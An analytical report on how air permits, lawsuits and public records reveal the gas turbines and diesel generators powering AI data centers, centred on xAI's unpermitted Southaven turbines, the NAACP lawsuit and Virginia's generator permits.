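On July 25, 2025, Brent Mayo, xAI's vice president of operations, emailed Mississippi's state regulator, MDEQ, about the company's plans for Southaven and said xAI believed it was allowed to run the turbines without permits. MDEQ's Jaricus Whitlock replied on July 29 with a two-paragraph letter agreeing that the turbines were exempt. He considered each one "mobile" because it would stay attached to a flatbed trailer and "temporary" because it would be on site for less than twelve months. News From The States reports that MDEQ made the exemption "contingent" on both conditions.

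The state's exemptions are in Rule 2.13.D, which lists 15 kinds of equipment that need no permit to build or operate. The list includes recreational heaters, equipment for preparing food for sale, and mobile sources. It does not include temporary equipment, and according to the NAACP, neither xAI nor MDEQ cited any authority for such an exemption. Another Mississippi rule suggests that temporary facilities are not exempt, because it allows the state's permit board to issue a statewide or multi-area permit for a facility that will be at a site only temporarily.

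xAI had a better argument about the word "mobile", which Rule 2.13.D doesn't define. A trailer is mobile in the ordinary sense, MDEQ administers the rule, and xAI asked the agency before the turbines arrived. The NAACP relied on an EPA definition under which a mobile source is a motor vehicle, a nonroad vehicle or a nonroad engine. EPA wrote that definition for its emissions reporting rules, so applying it to a state's permit exemptions requires a further argument. But Rule 2.13.D is part of Mississippi's state implementation plan (SIP), the set of air rules that each state submits to EPA. Once EPA approves a SIP, federal courts can enforce it, and they don't have to accept the state agency's reading.

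The NAACP's lawyers also emphasized the turbines' size. An SMT-130 is almost 100 feet long and weighs more than 200,000 pounds, and the turbines stand on concrete pads. Size alone is a weak argument, because EPA's definition of a nonroad engine has no weight limit and lists a trailer as evidence of portability.

The concrete pads matter more in deciding whether xAI had begun construction. A developer needs a major source permit before it begins "actual construction", meaning physical work of a permanent nature. Federal rules list foundations and underground pipework as examples. xAI might have argued that parking trailers isn't construction, but by May 2026, according to the NAACP, it had also poured concrete slabs, installed 17 transformers and run gas, water and electric lines to every turbine.

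MDEQ's second condition didn't hold for the whole fleet either. On July 30, 2026, two days before the first turbines had been on site for a year, the agency agreed to let 13 turbines run past the deadline. Even on Mississippi's own reading, those 13 would no longer meet the letter's terms.

### EPA's turbine standards of January 2026

EPA published new performance standards for gas turbines on January 15, 2026, and issued a correction in July. Under the standards, a turbine on a vehicle can still count as a stationary source. EPA wrote in the accompanying text that it had historically regulated turbines as stationary sources, "even those that may be portable".

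The older standard already contained the sentence about vehicles, so the turbines' status in August 2025 doesn't depend on EPA's January 2026 rule. The rule did make the opposite reading much harder to defend, and many people took it as a change in the law. Earthjustice, a nonprofit law group that represents the NAACP together with the Southern Environmental Law Center, captions a photo on its case page, *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, as showing the turbines running "nearly two weeks after the EPA ruled such turbines require permits". That is a little too strong, because performance standards limit emissions, while the duty to get a permit comes from the state's plan and the federal major source program.

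The new standards also created a category for temporary turbines, which may stay at a site for up to 24 months and must meet a NOx limit of 25 ppm. This is a concession to developers, because 25 ppm is more than ten times the limit in xAI's permits for permanent turbines, but it does not reclassify a turbine as mobile. At 25 ppm and a heat rate of 10,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour, about 62 MW of turbines running all year would reach the 250-ton threshold for a major source. The 27 turbines named in the NAACP's complaint have a capacity of at least 495 MW. A fleet that size would need a major source permit even if every unit qualified as temporary, unless its owner accepted enforceable limits on emissions or running time.

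EPA also provided that a turbine would be exempt from the performance standards if its manufacturer certified it to future nonroad standards. The exclusion that now keeps large turbines from being nonroad engines would then no longer apply to that turbine, and the twelve-month rule would help determine whether it was one.

No manufacturer can use this opening yet, because EPA has no nonroad standards for turbines. Its proposed standards entered White House review in October 2026. This review normally comes before an agency publishes a proposal and takes comments, so a final rule will probably take a while yet.

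If EPA finalizes the rule along these lines, a data center developer could tow in certified turbines and run them for up to a year without an air permit for the site. The certificate would list the manufacturer and model but not the customer or address. This proposal could matter more than the lawsuit against xAI to anyone who tracks AI facilities through air permits, because EPA can change the definitions for every later site, while the lawsuit concerns how existing definitions apply to turbines already in place.

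### The claims in *NAACP v. xAI*

The NAACP and its Mississippi conference sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech on April 14, 2026, in the federal court for northern Mississippi. They sued under the Clean Air Act's citizen suit provision, which lets private parties enforce the law. The provision requires 60 days' notice before suing on most claims, and the plaintiffs gave notice in February.

The NAACP makes three claims:

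1. xAI and MZX built and ran a stationary source without the construction and operating permits that Mississippi requires of large and small sources alike.
2. The plant could emit about 1,700 tons of NOx a year, so it also needed a PSD permit and the best available control technology.
3. The plant could emit about 19 tons of formaldehyde a year. The threshold for a major source of a single hazardous pollutant is 10 tons, and above it federal law requires additional controls, tests and reports.

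These tonnages come from the plaintiffs and assume full operation. They have risen as the turbine fleet has grown. The NAACP's expert put potential NOx emissions at about 2,508 tons in May, and by November the plaintiffs alleged more than 5,000 tons, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

The NAACP wants the court to declare the plant illegal, stop it from running without permits, order better controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 per violation per day. The penalties alone would probably not change xAI's behavior. Thomas estimates that AI computing earns about $30,000 per megawatt per day, so the maximum penalty for one violation would equal the earnings of about four megawatts. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would be $3.4 million a day, or the earnings of roughly 110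 MW. An order to shut the turbines down would harm xAI far more. On May 6, the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop them while the case continues.

xAI asked the court in June to dismiss the suit. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), a news summary that draws on CNBC and TechCrunch, xAI argued that its turbines were mobile and therefore exempt, that the NAACP had no right to sue, and that citizen suits of this kind are unconstitutional. It also pointed out that Mississippi's regulators had already accepted the turbines as mobile, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing* reported. The NAACP replied in advance to the last point by citing an earlier appeals court decision that let a citizen suit go ahead after a state agency had decided that no permit was necessary.

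### The Justice Department's motion

The Department of Justice also tried to end the case. On June 15 it filed *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), asking to join the suit as a plaintiff and then have the court dismiss it "with prejudice", so that the NAACP couldn't bring it again.

The department argued that the NAACP is enforcing the law on the public's behalf, because any penalties would go to the US Treasury. It said Article II of the Constitution gives that job to the executive branch, which may also decide not to enforce. The Clean Air Act lets the government intervene in any citizen suit, and the department argued that this right must include a right to end the suit.

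The Department of Justice's practical argument was national security. It wrote that the NAACP was trying to cut off power for AI work that supports the military operations of the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. In an October 12 brief, xAI told the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, that the US military "relies on Grok for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict", according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). Grok is xAI's chatbot and the family of models behind it. The brief didn't name the conflict.

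These filings suggest that some of xAI's computing runs finished models for a military customer, in addition to any training done there. No air permit would disclose this. How much of Colossus 2 does such work is unknown, and both the government and xAI had good reason to stress the military use in court.

The department's legal argument has a weakness whatever one's view of the Constitution. Under the Clean Air Act, EPA or the state can already block many citizen suits by bringing its own case and pursuing it diligently. The department wanted to stop the NAACP's suit without suing xAI itself. If its general right to intervene allowed that, the requirement of a diligent government case would mean very little.

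The statute gives the right to intervene to EPA's administrator, but the Justice Department had at first moved to intervene only in the name of the United States. In July it added EPA administrator Lee Zeldin, which Kanu and Wittenberg (2026) described in *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* as correcting an apparent mistake.

### The two rulings of October 2026

On October 19, Judge Debra Brown ruled on the government's motion, holding that EPA's administrator may join the case but may not end it alone, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The government had already appealed in September, arguing that her delay in ruling amounted to a refusal. She found that appeal premature, and the Fifth Circuit declined to pause the case. She gave the government until October 23 to file a formal pleading if it wanted to take part.

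On October 30 she denied xAI's own motion. Bot Mutiny quotes her conclusion that "the combustion turbines are not 'mobile sources' under Mississippi's SIP". She also held that the NAACP may sue under the Clean Air Act. She upheld the citizen suit provision as constitutional, reasoning that citizens who sue in their own name over harm to themselves aren't exercising the government's executive power.

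The rulings decided who may bring the case and rejected xAI's main argument for operating without a permit. They left open whether xAI broke the law, and the NAACP still has to prove its facts, including how much the turbines could emit. The first claim now looks fairly strong, because MZX owns the site, gas turbines emit NOx, and xAI's defense assumed that the turbines had no permits. The second and third claims depend more on expert estimates of emissions, though potential NOx emissions would have to be about a seventh of the NAACP's original figure to fall below the major source threshold.

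The request for an injunction was also still open in late November, when Earthjustice listed no ruling on it. To get one, the NAACP must show that it is likely to win the case, that its members would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, that the balance of harms favors it, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. The October 30 ruling helps with the first requirement. The national security argument failed as a reason to end the case, but it could be raised again under the last two requirements, because a judge has to weigh the consequences of shutting the turbines down.

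Delay may also help xAI, because the temporary turbines are due to be removed under a schedule that MDEQ set in July, and an injunction would have little effect once they were gone. The county's air board dismissed the appeal over Colossus 1 as moot for a similar reason. The NAACP could still seek penalties for past violations, so removing the turbines wouldn't necessarily end this case.

A letter like Mississippi's gives developers in other states only limited assurance. Before the rulings, the law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* that a win for the plaintiffs would confirm that a state agency's approval doesn't necessarily prevent private enforcement. However, other courts don't have to follow Judge Brown, and other states have their own lists of exemptions. The federal definitions are the same everywhere, so the NAACP's argument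 about performance standards should apply in other states more readily than Judge Brown's reading of Mississippi's plan.

### The documents that never exist

When a state treats turbines as mobile, it gives up a whole series of documents. For a plant as large as Southaven's temporary fleet, Mississippi and federal rules would have required these:

| Missing document | When the owner or agency would produce it | What an outsider would learn |
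|---|---|---|
| Construction permit application | Before construction | Number and type of turbines; expected emission rate |
| Air modeling study | With a major source application | Position of the stacks; emissions at full operation |
| Control technology analysis | With a major source application | Pollution controls and their cost |
| Public notice and comments | Before the decision | Early warning; objections and replies |
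| Construction permit | Before construction | Enforceable limits on emissions |
| Certification of construction | Before operation | Approximate date when the plant was ready |
| Operating permit and its application | After construction | Continuing limits and reporting duties |
| Start-up notice and NOx test | After the first start | Start date; proof that a turbine ran |
| Formaldehyde tests, monitoring records and reports | After start-up, then at intervals | Evidence of continued operation |

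The start-up notice and the tests, in the last two rows, have a different legal basis. Federal standards require them for a stationary turbine whether or not its state requires a permit, so MDEQ's letter couldn't waive them. But an operator that considers its turbines mobile is unlikely to send notices meant for stationary ones, and the NAACP alleges that xAI didn't do the formaldehyde tests or make the related reports. If EPA's nonroad rule takes effect, certified turbines could become legally exempt from these requirements.

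The exemption also removed nearly all the warning. MZX applied for its permanent plant on August 22, 2025, and received the permit more than six months later. The first temporary turbines were on site on August 1, 2025, so Mayo's email gave at most one week's notice.

That autumn, MDEQ had an application from MZX for the address, but it covered the permanent turbines xAI hoped to install. The NAACP describes these as entirely different makes and models from the turbines already powering Colossus 2, so a researcher could not have learned about the running turbines from the application. Information about the temporary turbines was in emails between MDEQ and xAI's consultants, which the agency had no duty to publish as it would a draft permit.

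## How the turbines at xAI's Memphis and Southaven sites were counted

The temporary turbines had no permit files, so outsiders had to rely on aerial photographs taken by environmental lawyers, government emails requested by lawyers and reporters, and neighbors' noise complaints. The publicly reported total rose from 15 to 35 in Memphis and from 18 to 69 in Southaven. Most of the Southaven totals published in 2026 were already out of date when they appeared.

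### Memphis: 15 in the application, 35 from the air

The Greater Memphis Chamber announced Colossus 1 on June 5, 2024, but gave few details about its power supply. Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, wrote in a letter to Musk that at least 16 turbines were on the site a week after the announcement.

Residents noticed the turbines first. After hearing from residents, the Southern Environmental Law Center asked the Shelby County Health Department on August 1 for any permits it had issued for the site, according to the center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. The department found none, which showed that the county had no permit for turbines people could see from outside the site. The request couldn't produce a count, because a public records request only covers documents an agency already holds. On August 26 the center, acting for three community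 and environmental groups, asked the county to investigate. By the next day, the OECD's international database of AI incidents had an entry on the turbines, *Elon Musk's xAI Faces Environmental Backlash Over Unpermitted Gas Turbines* (2024).

In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. Pallone writes that six of them appeared to be in use already. Aerial photographs that the center released on April 9 showed 35 turbines, 20 more than the application listed.

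Sriram's *Gas guzzler*, a Reuters story about the center's letter to the county, noted that Reuters could not verify the allegations and that xAI, the county and EPA had not immediately responded. Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, then said that only 15 of the 35 turbines were running. An ordinary photograph couldn't show how many were running, so the center arranged another flight with a thermal camera. Images taken on April 24 showed more than 30 turbines running.

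The center had a strong incentive to find a high number because it was preparing a lawsuit. But others can easily check a photograph of turbines standing in rows, and xAI later told the county's air board that the extra turbines were gone, conceding that they had been there.

Pallone's letter instead has xAI adding turbines between June 2025 and March 2026 until it had 35. That can't be right if the center photographed 35 in April 2025. Both years in the letter are probably one year too late. If so, xAI reached 35 turbines in March 2025, and the center photographed them within about a month.

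### What the cameras can show

An aerial photograph shows how many turbines a site has and often which models they are. At Southaven, the NAACP's lawyers identified the SMT-130s by their round exhaust stacks and the TM2500s by their rectangular ones. SCR equipment is also visible from the air because it adds a large boxy duct and a stack about as tall as a three-story building. A photograph can therefore help an outsider judge how much power a turbine could make and how much it pollutes.

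A thermal camera detects exhaust heat, so it shows which turbines are running at that moment. It doesn't show whether a turbine is at full or half output, and a unit that has just shut down may still look warm. A flight over Southaven on October 31, 2025, found 18 turbines, at least nine of them running. *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026) includes thermal drone images of more than a dozen running in early 2026.

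Operating hours are much better evidence of use. Action Network's *Shut Down the Unpermitted xAI Power Plant in Southaven*, a campaign petition, cites a November 2025 email in which xAI's consultants told MDEQ that many of the 18 turbines ran 16 to 24 hours a day and produced 13 to 25 MW each. If all 18 had run 16 hours a day, a flight at a random time would have found 12 running on average. The count of nine is somewhat lower, but the consultants gave those hours for many of the turbines, not all, and one flight is a tiny sample. The email's figures describe a prime power plant, though the petition is a secondhand source and its organizers wanted the plant closed.

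### Southaven: the consultant's emails

MZX Tech bought the Southaven site, a former Duke power plant, on July 16, 2025. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality accepted the turbines as mobile in a letter, *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines* (2025). According to the NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026), xAI had not given the turbines' number, model or capacity in its request.

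MDEQ therefore asked for details in August, September and October. The replies came from Trinity Consultants, which works for xAI:

| Date of email | What Trinity told MDEQ |
|---|---|
| August 18, 2025 | Three SMT-130s on site; 16 turbines planned |
| September 6 | 17 planned |
| September 10 | 18 planned, with a total output of 400.5 MW |
| November 25 | First day on site for each of the 18 |
| December 11 | Nine more on the way, for a total of 27 |

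These unpublished emails were the best record of the fleet. The NAACP's lawyers obtained them through public records requests and quoted them in February 2026. Even the agency's information was sometimes out of date. On September 6 it heard of a plan for 17 turbines, but Pallone points out that, according to dates xAI supplied later, 18 were already on the site by August 29.

The emails also differed on capacity. Trinity's November figures put the same 18 turbines at 354 MW instead of 400.5 MW because the emails used different ratings for the machines. The September email counted an SMT-130 as 16.5 MW, and the November email counted it as 13 MW. A researcher who obtained only one of the emails could have been off by more than a tenth and had no way to notice. The state put the temporary units at about 400 MW, according to Mississippi Today's *Southaven residents fear pollution, complain of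 noise*.

The Southern Environmental Law Center says the first public sign of the turbines was a wave of noise complaints in November 2025, but the Tri-State Defender reports that residents had already brought up the noise over the summer. Both could be true, since people may hear a hum for weeks before they learn its cause. One resident told Floodlight that she didn't know xAI was coming until black fences went up across the street from her house.

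### From 27 turbines to 69

xAI said in January 2026 that it was running 27 turbines, according to The Next Web's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (2026). The NAACP confirmed the number with a satellite image taken on February 9 and used it again in its complaint of April 14.

The NAACP counted 33 turbines in May, when it asked for an injunction, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*. The state counted 46 that month, according to Mississippi Today's *Elon Musk’s xAI adds more unpermitted gas generators for data centers* (2026). The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told the outlet that xAI didn't have to notify the agency when adding mobile turbines. The agency said it was "evaluating the situation" when asked whether there was any limit on the number.

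On July 14, Reuters' *Pollution from Musk's unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) raised the total to 59, after the reporters obtained more emails between Trinity and MDEQ through their own records request. The Next Web reports that at least 57 of the turbines were at Southaven and two were at an unidentified site. The emails included manufacturers' emissions data for only 32 of the turbines, so Reuters could estimate pollution for only about half the fleet.

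In June, xAI filed a declaration in the lawsuit giving the number of turbines over time, and an amended exhibit followed on July 13. Pallone used these court papers to count at least 60 turbines in his letter of July 28. He wrote that the legal fights had provided "some of the only transparency" into xAI's operations. On July 30, the state signed an order that listed 69 turbines.

### The agreed order of July 30

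An agreed order is a binding order whose terms a regulator and a company negotiate and both sign. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026) is between MZX Tech and the commission, which acted through MDEQ. It has a few pages of terms and a three-page appendix with a row for every turbine. These are four of the 69 rows:

| Unit | Model | Emission control | Nameplate capacity (MW) | Expected output (MW) | Date added | Retirement date |
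|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SMT-130 | SCR and oxidation catalyst | 16.48 | 13 | Aug 1, 2025 | Dec 31, 2026 |
| 12 | TM2500 (Gen 6) | Demineralized water | 25 | 22 | Aug 26, 2025 | Aug 25, 2026 |
| 34 | Mitsubishi FT8 | Demineralized water | 30 | 30 | Mar 24, 2026 | Mar 23, 2027 |
| 69 | Mitsubishi FT8 | Demineralized water | 30 | 30 | July 15, 2026 | July 14, 2027 |

The fleet consists of 34 TM2500s, 21 FT8s and 14 SMT-130s. Only the SMT-130s have SCR. The other 55 turbines inject purified water to cool the flame, which reduces NOx emissions, though by much less than SCR does.

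The appendix has most of what an outsider would want from a permit application, plus arrival dates, which an application can't contain. The expected output assumes air at 59 degrees Fahrenheit, but turbines lose power in hot air, so the fleet's real maximum on a Mississippi summer afternoon would be lower.

The order set these conditions:

- MZX may not bring in any more mobile turbines after July 15, 2026.
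- Each turbine must keep its emission controls running and stop operating by its retirement date.
- Every two weeks, MZX must tell MDEQ which turbines it has deactivated.
- Within 60 days, MZX must begin testing the 14 SMT-130s for carbon monoxide, nitrogen dioxide and volatile organic compounds. It must report the results within 30 days of each test.
- After the tests, MZX must monitor temperature and pressure on those 14 continuously and send MDEQ the data every two weeks.

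If MZX breaks a condition for a turbine, that turbine immediately stops counting as mobile and needs a permit. In return, the state agreed that running the turbines without permits had not violated Mississippi's rules.

A turbine's exhaust is hot only when the turbine is running, so MDEQ should be able to use the temperature data to work out when each SMT-130 operated. But these are the smallest turbines on the site. The order requires no tests or operating data for the other 55, and it doesn't require MZX to report fuel use or electricity generated for any of the 69. It also doesn't require MDEQ to publish the reports, so outsiders may have to request them, as they did the emails.

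The appendix lists the units by number, from 1 to 69, without serial numbers, so nobody could use it to follow a turbine to its next site. Pallone asked SpaceXAI for information that would help track the turbines, including the year each was made, where it had run, and whether the company planned to move it after twelve months.

Most of the retirement dates fall exactly one day short of a year after each turbine's arrival, so they just apply the state's twelve-month condition and don't indicate when xAI expects its permanent plant to be ready. The 14 SMT-130s instead all have the same date, December 31, 2026, which is later than the twelve-month limit for 13 of them. (The fourteenth arrived in January 2026, so its year won't be up.) According to the order, MZX asked for the extra time because supply problems had delayed some of the permanent turbines. The request shows that construction was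 running late and suggests that in July the company expected some permanent capacity by about the end of 2026.

### Objections to the order

The Southern Environmental Law Center told the Memphis Flyer that the order "was negotiated in secret" without the affected communities, and called it a "stark reversal" of xAI's promise to run the turbines for one year. Laura Thoms, Earthjustice's enforcement director, said MDEQ was "complicit in xAI's lawlessness."

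The complaint about secrecy seems fair. MDEQ had held a hearing on the permanent plant in February, but it announced the order only after both sides had signed it. Whether the charge of a reversal is fair depends on what xAI promised. MDEQ's condition applied to each turbine, and 56 of the 69 still have to stop within a year of arriving. But the residents live next to the whole fleet, and the order lets it operate for almost two years, from August 2025 to July 2027.

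MDEQ declined to explain the extension beyond the text of the order, according to Mississippi Today's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (2026). In the order, the agency says that it was using its discretion and that the SMT-130s can meet the limits in the permanent plant's permit. The ability to meet those limits is a reasonable basis for choosing which turbines may stay longest, since it favors the cleanest ones. But the agency relied on the manufacturer's specifications to conclude that the SMT-130s can meet them, and the tests to check this had not yet been done.

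SpaceXAI presented the order on its website as a fixed schedule for removing all 69 turbines as permanent power comes online. It also told the Memphis Flyer that monitoring showed local air "continues to meet or exceed EPA standards." The NAACP disputed this for ozone in its complaint, saying that several years of readings in Memphis and the county around Southaven had exceeded the federal standard. Air monitors measure pollution from every source in the area, so they can't measure the turbines' emissions separately.

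### The first shutdowns

At the end of August 2026 the company announced on X that it had "successfully powered down" 11 turbines (Bennett, 2026, *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*). The July schedule set retirement dates between August 18 and 28 for 11 TM2500s, so the company was on schedule. As signed in July, the schedule required no more shutdowns until December 17.

*SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven* (Hardiman, 2026) described the same 11 turbines as removed, but the order requires only that they stop operating. The company has separately said it will remove all of them by July 2027. Until it does, a count from an aerial photograph could include turbines that no longer run, and only a thermal image or MZX's reports to the state would show which ones still do.

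### How far the public lagged behind

Neighbors brought the Memphis turbines to public attention within about two months of their arrival in June 2024. It took ten months, and a flight over the site, to learn how many there were. When the mayor made a claim about how many were running, it took only two weeks to check it with a thermal imaging flight.

In Southaven, the first turbines arrived on August 1, 2025. The public found out about three months later by the law center's dating, or within weeks if residents were already complaining that summer. Neighbors were again the first to notice, and the October 31 flight provided a reliable count two months after the eighteenth turbine arrived. MDEQ had known of the plan since July and of the intended number since August.

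The appendix's arrival dates make it possible to check each later total against the number of turbines on the site when it came out:

| Date | Public total | Where it came from | On site, by the appendix's dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 31, 2025 | 18 | Aerial photographs | 18 |
| February 13, 2026 | 27 | Consultant's emails and a satellite image | 27 |
| April 14 | 27 | The NAACP's complaint | 37 |
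| May 6 | 33 | The injunction request, as described by Earthjustice | 54 |
| May | 46 | The state's answer to Mississippi Today | 45 to 58, depending on the day |
| July 14 | 59 | Emails that Reuters requested | 67 |
| July 28 | At least 60 | Court exhibits that Pallone used | 69 |
| July 30 | 69 | Agreed order | 69 |

The totals of 27 in April, 33 in May, 59 and 60 had all been correct three to six weeks before publication. xAI added 31 turbines between March 24 and May 9, so a six-week-old count could be 21 turbines too low, though the same delay would be small for an ordinary power plant.

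The appendix doesn't fully match other counts. The NAACP counted at least 27 turbines in an image from January 3, 2026, but the appendix lists the twenty-seventh as added on January 6, so "date added" may be slightly later than the date of arrival. The gap is larger on April 7, when the NAACP's close-up satellite image showed 27 turbines and the appendix has 37. The ten newer turbines may have been outside the picture, or the lawyers may have missed them. The court exhibits also differ from the appendix by one turbine in early May. The two turbines that Reuters couldn't place might be the two that the appendix lists as added at Southaven on June 9 and 10, but the dates alone aren't enough to confirm this.

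Records requests gave the most detail in Southaven, including turbine models, capacities and dates, but they were slow and each showed the site at a single moment. Flights and satellite images were quicker and didn't depend on the company's cooperation. The lawsuit made xAI put its own count into a public court file. MDEQ could have kept the public count current by publishing the consultant's lists as they came in. The order finally gave a total that matched the site, partly because MZX had agreed two weeks earlier to stop adding turbines.

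## Diesel backup generator permits in Virginia

Nearly every large data center has diesel backup generators, even if it buys all its power from the grid, and most states require an air permit for the larger fleets. For a grid-fed site, this is usually the only air permit. Northern Virginia has the world's densest cluster of data centers, so its permits are the best place to see how much an outsider can learn from backup generators.

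Operators choose diesel generators because they cost less than batteries and run longer. According to Latitude Media, the generators cost about $1,000 per kilowatt and can run for up to 96 hours on fuel stored at the site. A four-hour battery costs about $1,300 per kilowatt.

Diesel engines also emit a lot of NOx, and a large data center has dozens of them. A typical 2,750-kilowatt unit in Loudoun County may emit 53 pounds an hour. Virginia lets an emergency engine run for at most 500 hours a year, and in that time three of these units would emit about 40 tons, the state's cutoff for a permit.

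### What Virginia publishes

Virginia's Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) keeps a public list, *Issued Air Permits for Data Centers* (2026), with each site's name, registration number, permit date, permit type and county. The list had about 195 entries on September 8, 2026, up from 177 in November 2024, when Virginia Mercury (2024) counted 85 in Loudoun County, 42 for Amazon and 14 for Microsoft. It doesn't give the number of generators or their capacity. Those are in the permits, which specify the model and rating of each engine.

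The list has some traps for anyone using it to find or date AI facilities:

- The date is usually that of the latest permit. An Amazon site may show 2025 because it added engines that year, although its first buildings are much older.
- Some sites have several entries. Visa's has four.
- Many of the sites have nothing to do with AI. Bank of America, Freddie Mac and a hospital company are all on the list, and an engine's rating is the same whatever computers it backs up.
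- Pending applications aren't on it, so a reader sees a project only after DEQ has approved its engines.

A permit may also cover more or less than one campus. Virginia DEQ's *Data Center Air Permits Guidelines* (2025) generally treats sites with the same owner as one source if they are less than an eighth of a mile apart, and as separate sources if they are at least a quarter of a mile apart. DEQ decides case by case for distances in between, and it doesn't plan to reopen old decisions because of these thresholds.

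The permit date gives a rough idea of a project's timing. A developer can't start building the backup power system without a permit, but it can start on the data halls, which hold the servers. If it doesn't start on the generators within 18 months, the permit lapses unless Virginia's Department of Environmental Quality extends it. A recent permit therefore suggests that the developer means to build fairly soon, and the data halls may already be going up.

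### Sizing Vantage's VA2 from its generators

Vantage runs its VA2 data center in Loudoun County on gas turbines. In March 2023 it applied to install 40 emergency generators of 2,750 kilowatts each, or 110 MW. The permit that Virginia DEQ (2023) issued that September covers 49, because DEQ had already approved nine others in April. The full emergency fleet totals about 135 MW, and the March application leaves out nearly a fifth of it.

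The computers at VA2 need much less than 135 MW, because the fleet includes spares and also has to power the cooling. DEQ's guidelines describe most data centers as "n+2", meaning that they have two more generators than they need. The guidelines don't specify how many working generators share the two spares, and this makes a large difference:

| Step | High estimate | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|
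| Emergency generators in the permit | 135 MW | 135 MW |
| Subtract spares | Two in the whole fleet: 129 MW | Two in every group of seven: 96 MW |
| Allow for running below the rating | At 90 percent: 116 MW | At 80 percent: 77 MW |
| Remove cooling and other overhead | Divide by 1.18: 99 MW | Divide by 1.4: 55 MW |

The 1.18 is roughly the overhead in Newkirk and colleagues' model of an AI data center, and the 1.4 would suit a site with less efficient cooling. The loading percentages and the groups of seven are plausible assumptions. With these figures, the computers at VA2 could draw between 55 and 99 MW at full use. The same calculation with the application's 110 MW would have given 45 to 80 MW.

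The range could be even wider. In *data centers’ diesel generators are a top concern for Virginians*, Main (2026) takes DEQ's guidelines to mean two or three levels of redundancy. If that meant three full sets of generators, the whole site would need only about 45 MW.

### The gas plant in the same permit

VA2's permit also covers its eight 16.5 MW gas turbines, which are Solar SMT-130s with SCR and a NOx limit of 2 ppm. Each burns up to 161 MMBtu an hour, which gives a heat rate of about 9,760 Btu per kilowatt-hour. Two more diesel generators serve only to start the turbines. These "black start" units are worth looking for in any permit, because a plant needs them only if it may have to start without the grid.

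The permit doesn't specify whether the turbines supply prime or backup power, but Virginia DEQ's *Stationary Source Assessment* (2026) describes them as the site's primary power source. Vantage began building the turbine plant on November 3, 2023, and the turbines started normal operation on April 1, 2024, six and a half months after the permit. DEQ's date is the better one for the start of operation, since a contractor tested the turbines' exhaust in September 2024. Cleanview gives a later date, September 2025, for when the site began to run entirely on turbines.

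The turbines' running time can be used to check the estimate from the diesel generators. Vantage reported 47,768 turbine-hours for 2025, so on average about 5.5 of the eight turbines were running. At full output, they would have supplied 90 MW. The turbines ran normally, with their emission controls working, for all but 637 of those hours, and the permit requires those controls to work at half load and above. If the turbines stayed above half load in those hours, they supplied at least 44 MW on average.

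The diesel estimate implies that the whole site, including cooling, would need 77 to 116 MW at full use. If it averaged 70 to 80 percent of that maximum, as Newkirk and colleagues assume for training servers, it would draw 54 to 93 MW. That range fits the turbine data well. Main's reading fits the turbine data poorly, because a site that needs at most 45 MW could hardly average 44 MW or more.

Vantage has much better data because its permit requires it to record each turbine's load at least every 15 minutes. For a site that gets its primary power from turbines, those records are almost as good as a utility meter's. DEQ can ask for production data and operating schedules, and Virginia's public records law determines what DEQ must then release.

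Few other sites allow this kind of check. The Piedmont Environmental Council, a local conservation group, wrote in *Join Us for a Q&A* (2026) that VA2 is the only data center in Virginia it knows to be running on its own gas turbines.

### Counting the generators

Published counts of Virginia's data center generators rose from about 9,000 to over 13,000 in less than a year. Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Center’s Polluting Generators*, published in December 2025, says there "are" about 9,000 in the state. The law firm Williams Mullen gives the same figure as the number the state has "permitted", so the article's figure is almost certainly also a count of permitted generators. In August 2026, Virginia Conservation Network, a coalition of environmental groups, reported that data centers held air permits for over 13,000 generators, citing DEQ's list as of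 June 1.

Two other counts fall in between. Sierra Club's *A Secret Coal Plant in the DC Suburbs* surveyed state permits and found about 10,500 permitted generators, averaging 2,500 kilowatts. The Better Data Center Project's *Diesel Generators at Data Centers* reports more than 10,500 at the end of 2025, with a total capacity of 27 GW.

These figures count permitted generators, some of which may be installed years later or never. The rise to 13,000 mostly reflects how fast DEQ was approving generators, though some of it may come from differences in counting. DEQ's list has about 30 permits dated between January 1 and June 1, 2026. They would have had to average more than 80 generators each to add 2,500, and some of them only revised older permits. Earlier permits averaged about 60 generators each, though new campuses tend to be larger.

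Virginia Conservation Network puts the capacity of Virginia's operating data centers at just over 10 GW, compared with 27 GW of permitted backup generators. The difference includes both spare generators and generators for unbuilt sites, and a statewide total doesn't show how much comes from each.

### Why permits are poor evidence of use

In 2023 Northern Virginia's data centers emitted only about 4 to 7 percent of what their permits allowed, according to *Northern Virginia data center air pollution rivals power plant emissions*, a VCU News article about research at Virginia Commonwealth University. The article also says most data centers run their generators "about 5% of the time". That can't mean 5 percent of the year, which would be 438 hours. *Intro to Data Centers and Air Quality* (Barnes, 2025), a presentation to a Pennsylvania advisory committee, puts testing at about 10 hours a year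 per generator.

VA2's figures are similar. Its diesel generators emitted 17.7 tons of NOx in 2025. At the permitted rate of 53 pounds an hour per engine, that equals about 13 hours at full output for each. The permit allows 29 hours of scheduled testing and 500 hours in total.

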